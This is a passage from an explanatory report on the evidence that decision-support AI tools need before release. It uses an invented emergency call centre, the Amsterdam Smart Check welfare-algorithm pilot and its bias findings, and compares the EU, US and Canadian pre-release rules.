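| Objection on file | Developers: version 1.0 is already better than the standard questions |
| Signed | Medical director; independent reviewer |

Neither partial release would have met the target. If the centre used the tool only for calls with an estimate, the gain would be 4.9 patients per 1,000 of those calls. With the warning alone, it would be about 1. A lower threshold is more promising, because the centre was willing to accept 30 more transfers and the tool reduced transfers by 10. The developers can choose the new threshold using the stored estimates from the silent trial, but they need new calls to test it.

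The developers' objection is good. Call-takers with version 1.0 pass on more critical patients and make 14 fewer unnecessary transfers. The centre counts nine unnecessary transfers as equal to one patient found, so the net benefit is about 6 patients per 1,000 calls, compared with about 2 for a tool that only just met both marks. The centre should probably have set its mark in terms of net benefit, and it can do so for the next version. Changing the mark for version 1.0 after seeing the results would encourage developers to look for whichever measure their tool passes.

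### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam spent years testing Smart Check, a tool for screening welfare applications, and then decided not to release it. City staff began designing the tool in 2019. Normally a caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted fewer investigations, with a higher share of them ending in rejection. It also wanted the tool to outperform caseworkers and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

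Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the model, which the city disclosed to journalists. It was an explainable boosting machine, which lets staff see how each input changes the score. It used 15 facts, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender and nationality. The city trained it on past investigations, using a label, "investigation worthy", that depended on staff judgment. More than half of those cases had the label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people.

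In the first test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. This first model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants differently, and which group it was biased against depended on the measure used.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
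| Applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Caseworkers had the opposite bias and more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

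The developers then changed how much each training case counted. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to the others, and they did the reverse among the remaining cases. This nearly closed the gap on the city's chosen measure, but it widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong and the gap between parents and other applicants. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

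In 2023 the city piloted the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications, this time with real consequences. Lighthouse Reports found that the number of investigations rose, while the share of investigations that were justified barely changed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others.

The city's account is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The pilot's design makes this disagreement hard to settle. Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed the same applications, but Lighthouse Reports says that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening, leaving nothing to compare it with. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public notice in the Algorithm Register,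 describes employees checking the applications that the model had flagged. These checks cannot show which applications caseworkers would have flagged on their own.

The pilot may also have been too small to measure bias. Suppose it covered 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the women and 8.2% of the men. The rate for women is 22% higher in relative terms, but the difference is only 1.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. The city could reasonably call such a result inconclusive.

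Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low, probably because the model was trained on cases where more than half deserved investigation. The city could have raised the threshold. Nobody has a clear explanation for why the bias reversed.

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be sure that the model did not discriminate. The city council agreed in April 2024. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

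In March 2022, the Participation Council, a panel of benefit recipients and advocates, told the city to drop the project. The council considered it disproportionate to score everyone when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, who advised the city, argued that reweighting could not make the model fair, because a correction for migrants as a whole might still leave migrant women worse off, and such biases would be hard to detect. He suggested that the city instead look for people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied.

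Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that the city had gone back to relying on caseworkers whose bias it had measured. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff.

The city was right to stop the pilot. It had required the tool to be free from bias but could not show that it was, and its applicants could not take their claims elsewhere. The city then promised a report on bias among caseworkers but has repeatedly postponed it, and Berkers's complaint is strongest as a criticism of that delay. Deciding not to release a tool leaves the old process in place, so the organisation should also record what it will do about faults that testing found in that process.

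### What the law requires before release

The rules differ in the evidence they demand and, more importantly, in who checks it.

| Rule | Evidence before release | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Risk management, tests against thresholds set in advance, and suitable accuracy | Usually the provider; an outside body for many medical devices |
| US device law | Evidence of safety and effectiveness, often by comparison with an existing device | The FDA |
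| US memorandum M-25-21, for federal agencies | Tests that reflect real-world outcomes, and an impact assessment | A reviewer inside the agency, then the official who accepts the risk |
| US health-record certification | Information about the tool, until 28 December 2026 | Certification bodies |
| Canada's directive, for federal departments | An impact assessment and checks of the data for bias | Expert reviewers and senior officials, depending on the risk |

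Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout the system's life and to test the system against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy. Before release, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most systems on the Act's high-risk list, including emergency-call tools, the provider does this assessment itself. AI in a product such as a medical device goes through the assessment for that product, which often involves an independent body.

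According to Leaseurope, a trade association, these duties start on the same postponed dates as Article 13: 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay was meant to give companies access to technical standards and guidelines before the duties applied. Until then, a buyer who wants this evidence has to ask for it in the contract.

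**US device review.** For most moderate-risk devices, the developer must show the FDA that the software is as safe and effective as a similar device already on the market. High-risk devices need their own evidence, usually from clinical studies. A tool can be similar to an older device without helping users make better decisions, so a cleared tool may still need the user test. Software for patients or caregivers can also count as a device.

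The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. The memorandum requires US federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that this includes AI used in emergency services, medical risk assessment and the detection of benefit fraud. Agencies must compare a tool's expected benefit with their existing process, even if they can test the model only by sending queries. Someone in the agency who did not develop the tool reviews the assessment and can raise concerns, but has no veto. A named official signs to accept the risk.

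Agencies can also avoid the tests in several ways. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. That officer can also waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security gave its chief AI officer the power to waive any requirement in its AI directive, including the bans on particular uses, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026).

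The definition of "principal basis" matters even more for decision support. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management told agencies how to apply it to hiring. According to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*, AI that summarises or screens applications is generally not high-impact if officials independently review the underlying record, but it is high-impact if they merely ratify the output. An agency can find out whether officials review or ratify by including wrong outputs in a user test. The call-takers in the invented example could not review a warning independently, so the tests required for high-impact AI would apply if a federal agency ran the centre.

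Compliance has been uneven. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet the requirements or stop using the AI, and FedScoop contacted 28 of them for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs completed the compliance entries for 90 high-impact uses and withdrew four others. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed the independent review was unfinished.

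American hospitals mostly buy health record software certified under rules from the health department's technology office, ONC. Healthcare Dive reported that a rule finalised in 2023 required developers of certified software to give users information about its predictive tools, including their value, proper use, known risks and maintenance. The rule set no minimum accuracy, but it gave hospitals information they could check.

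In December 2025 ONC proposed removing these requirements, citing a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to the law firm Reed Smith. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep them. ONC dropped many of its other proposed cuts but made this one final in October 2026. From 28 December 2026, the final rule removes the information requirements and the duty to manage the tools' risks, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises providers to review their contracts, since many features that certification used to guarantee will now depend on those contracts. A hospital should therefore ask for validation results before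 it signs one.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. The department must check the data for unintended bias before launch. It also answers a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels. Experts must review systems at the second level and above. Of the five sets of rules, this one ties the seniority of the approver most directly to the risk. The third level needs approval from the department's most senior official, and the fourth from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

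### Changes that void the evidence

The table shows which tests the invented centre would repeat after a change to the tool or to how staff use it.

| Change | What it can affect | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or warning threshold | Which calls get a warning, and why | Past cases, silent trial, check of stated reasons, user test |
| New population, such as callers to a second service | How often warnings are right | Past cases and a silent trial there; the user test if warnings are right much more or less often |
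| New user group, such as volunteers | How people respond to right and wrong warnings | User test |
| Shorter time limit | Which facts the tool has, and whether anyone can read the screen | Silent trial and user test at the new limit |
| New wording on the screen | What users believe and check | Check of stated reasons, user test |

Suppose the centre cuts the limit from 90 seconds to 60. A warning that appears 60 seconds into the call now arrives too late, although the model is as accurate as before. If volunteers replace the call-takers, the accuracy results still hold, but nobody knows whether volunteers will follow false warnings.

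Official rules make a similar distinction. OMB defines a significant modification as one that makes earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading, and it includes changes to the context of use. Under the EU AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. The FDA can approve a plan for certain changes in advance, so the developer can make them later without a new application. An organisation could likewise agree beforehand which small updates need only a repeat of the tests on past cases.

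A tool can become less accurate even though nobody has changed it, for example because callers' habits shift or a new illness spreads. Ko (2026) lists this gradual drift among the things to control in predictive tools, and version management among those to control in generative tools. The invented centre could compare warnings with outcomes every month and repeat the silent trial if fewer than 25% of warnings were right for two months in a row.

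### The cost of waiting

Long testing can delay a useful tool. FedScoop's *The White House wants quicker AI adoption. Can agencies make it happen?* reports that AI tools spend months in government review and are often out of date by the time staff get them. In a call centre, a delay could have worse effects than outdated software. Repeating the silent trial takes about 40 days, or 8,000 calls. If version 1.0 helps call-takers pass on 4.4 more critical patients per 1,000 calls, about 35 patients will wait longer than necessary during that time.

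That estimate assumes the tool works as well in practice as it did in the simulation. The kidney model also had strong results before its silent trial, but it did no better than guessing on live cases, so releasing it early would have helped nobody. Still, the possible loss is large enough that the centre should not simply wait.

The best reply is to require more evidence for riskier uses and to loosen the limits on a tool as the evidence for it grows. FedScoop's commentary itself recommends approving limited deployments sooner. In the invented centre, the five supervised call-takers handle 40 of the 200 calls a day, so they would pass on about 7 of those 35 patients sooner, with a nurse ready to catch mistakes. A tool whose mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, such as one that suggests which routine letters to answer first, could go into use after tests on past cases and a short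 user test.

Releasing a tool in stages has its own risks. Amsterdam's pilot was a limited release, but applicants still faced real investigations. A few weeks of supervised use will also rarely reveal an uncommon but serious error. A pilot can also continue for years because nobody decides to end it. Each stage therefore needs its own pass marks and an end date, after which staff stop using the tool unless someone signs off on the next stage.
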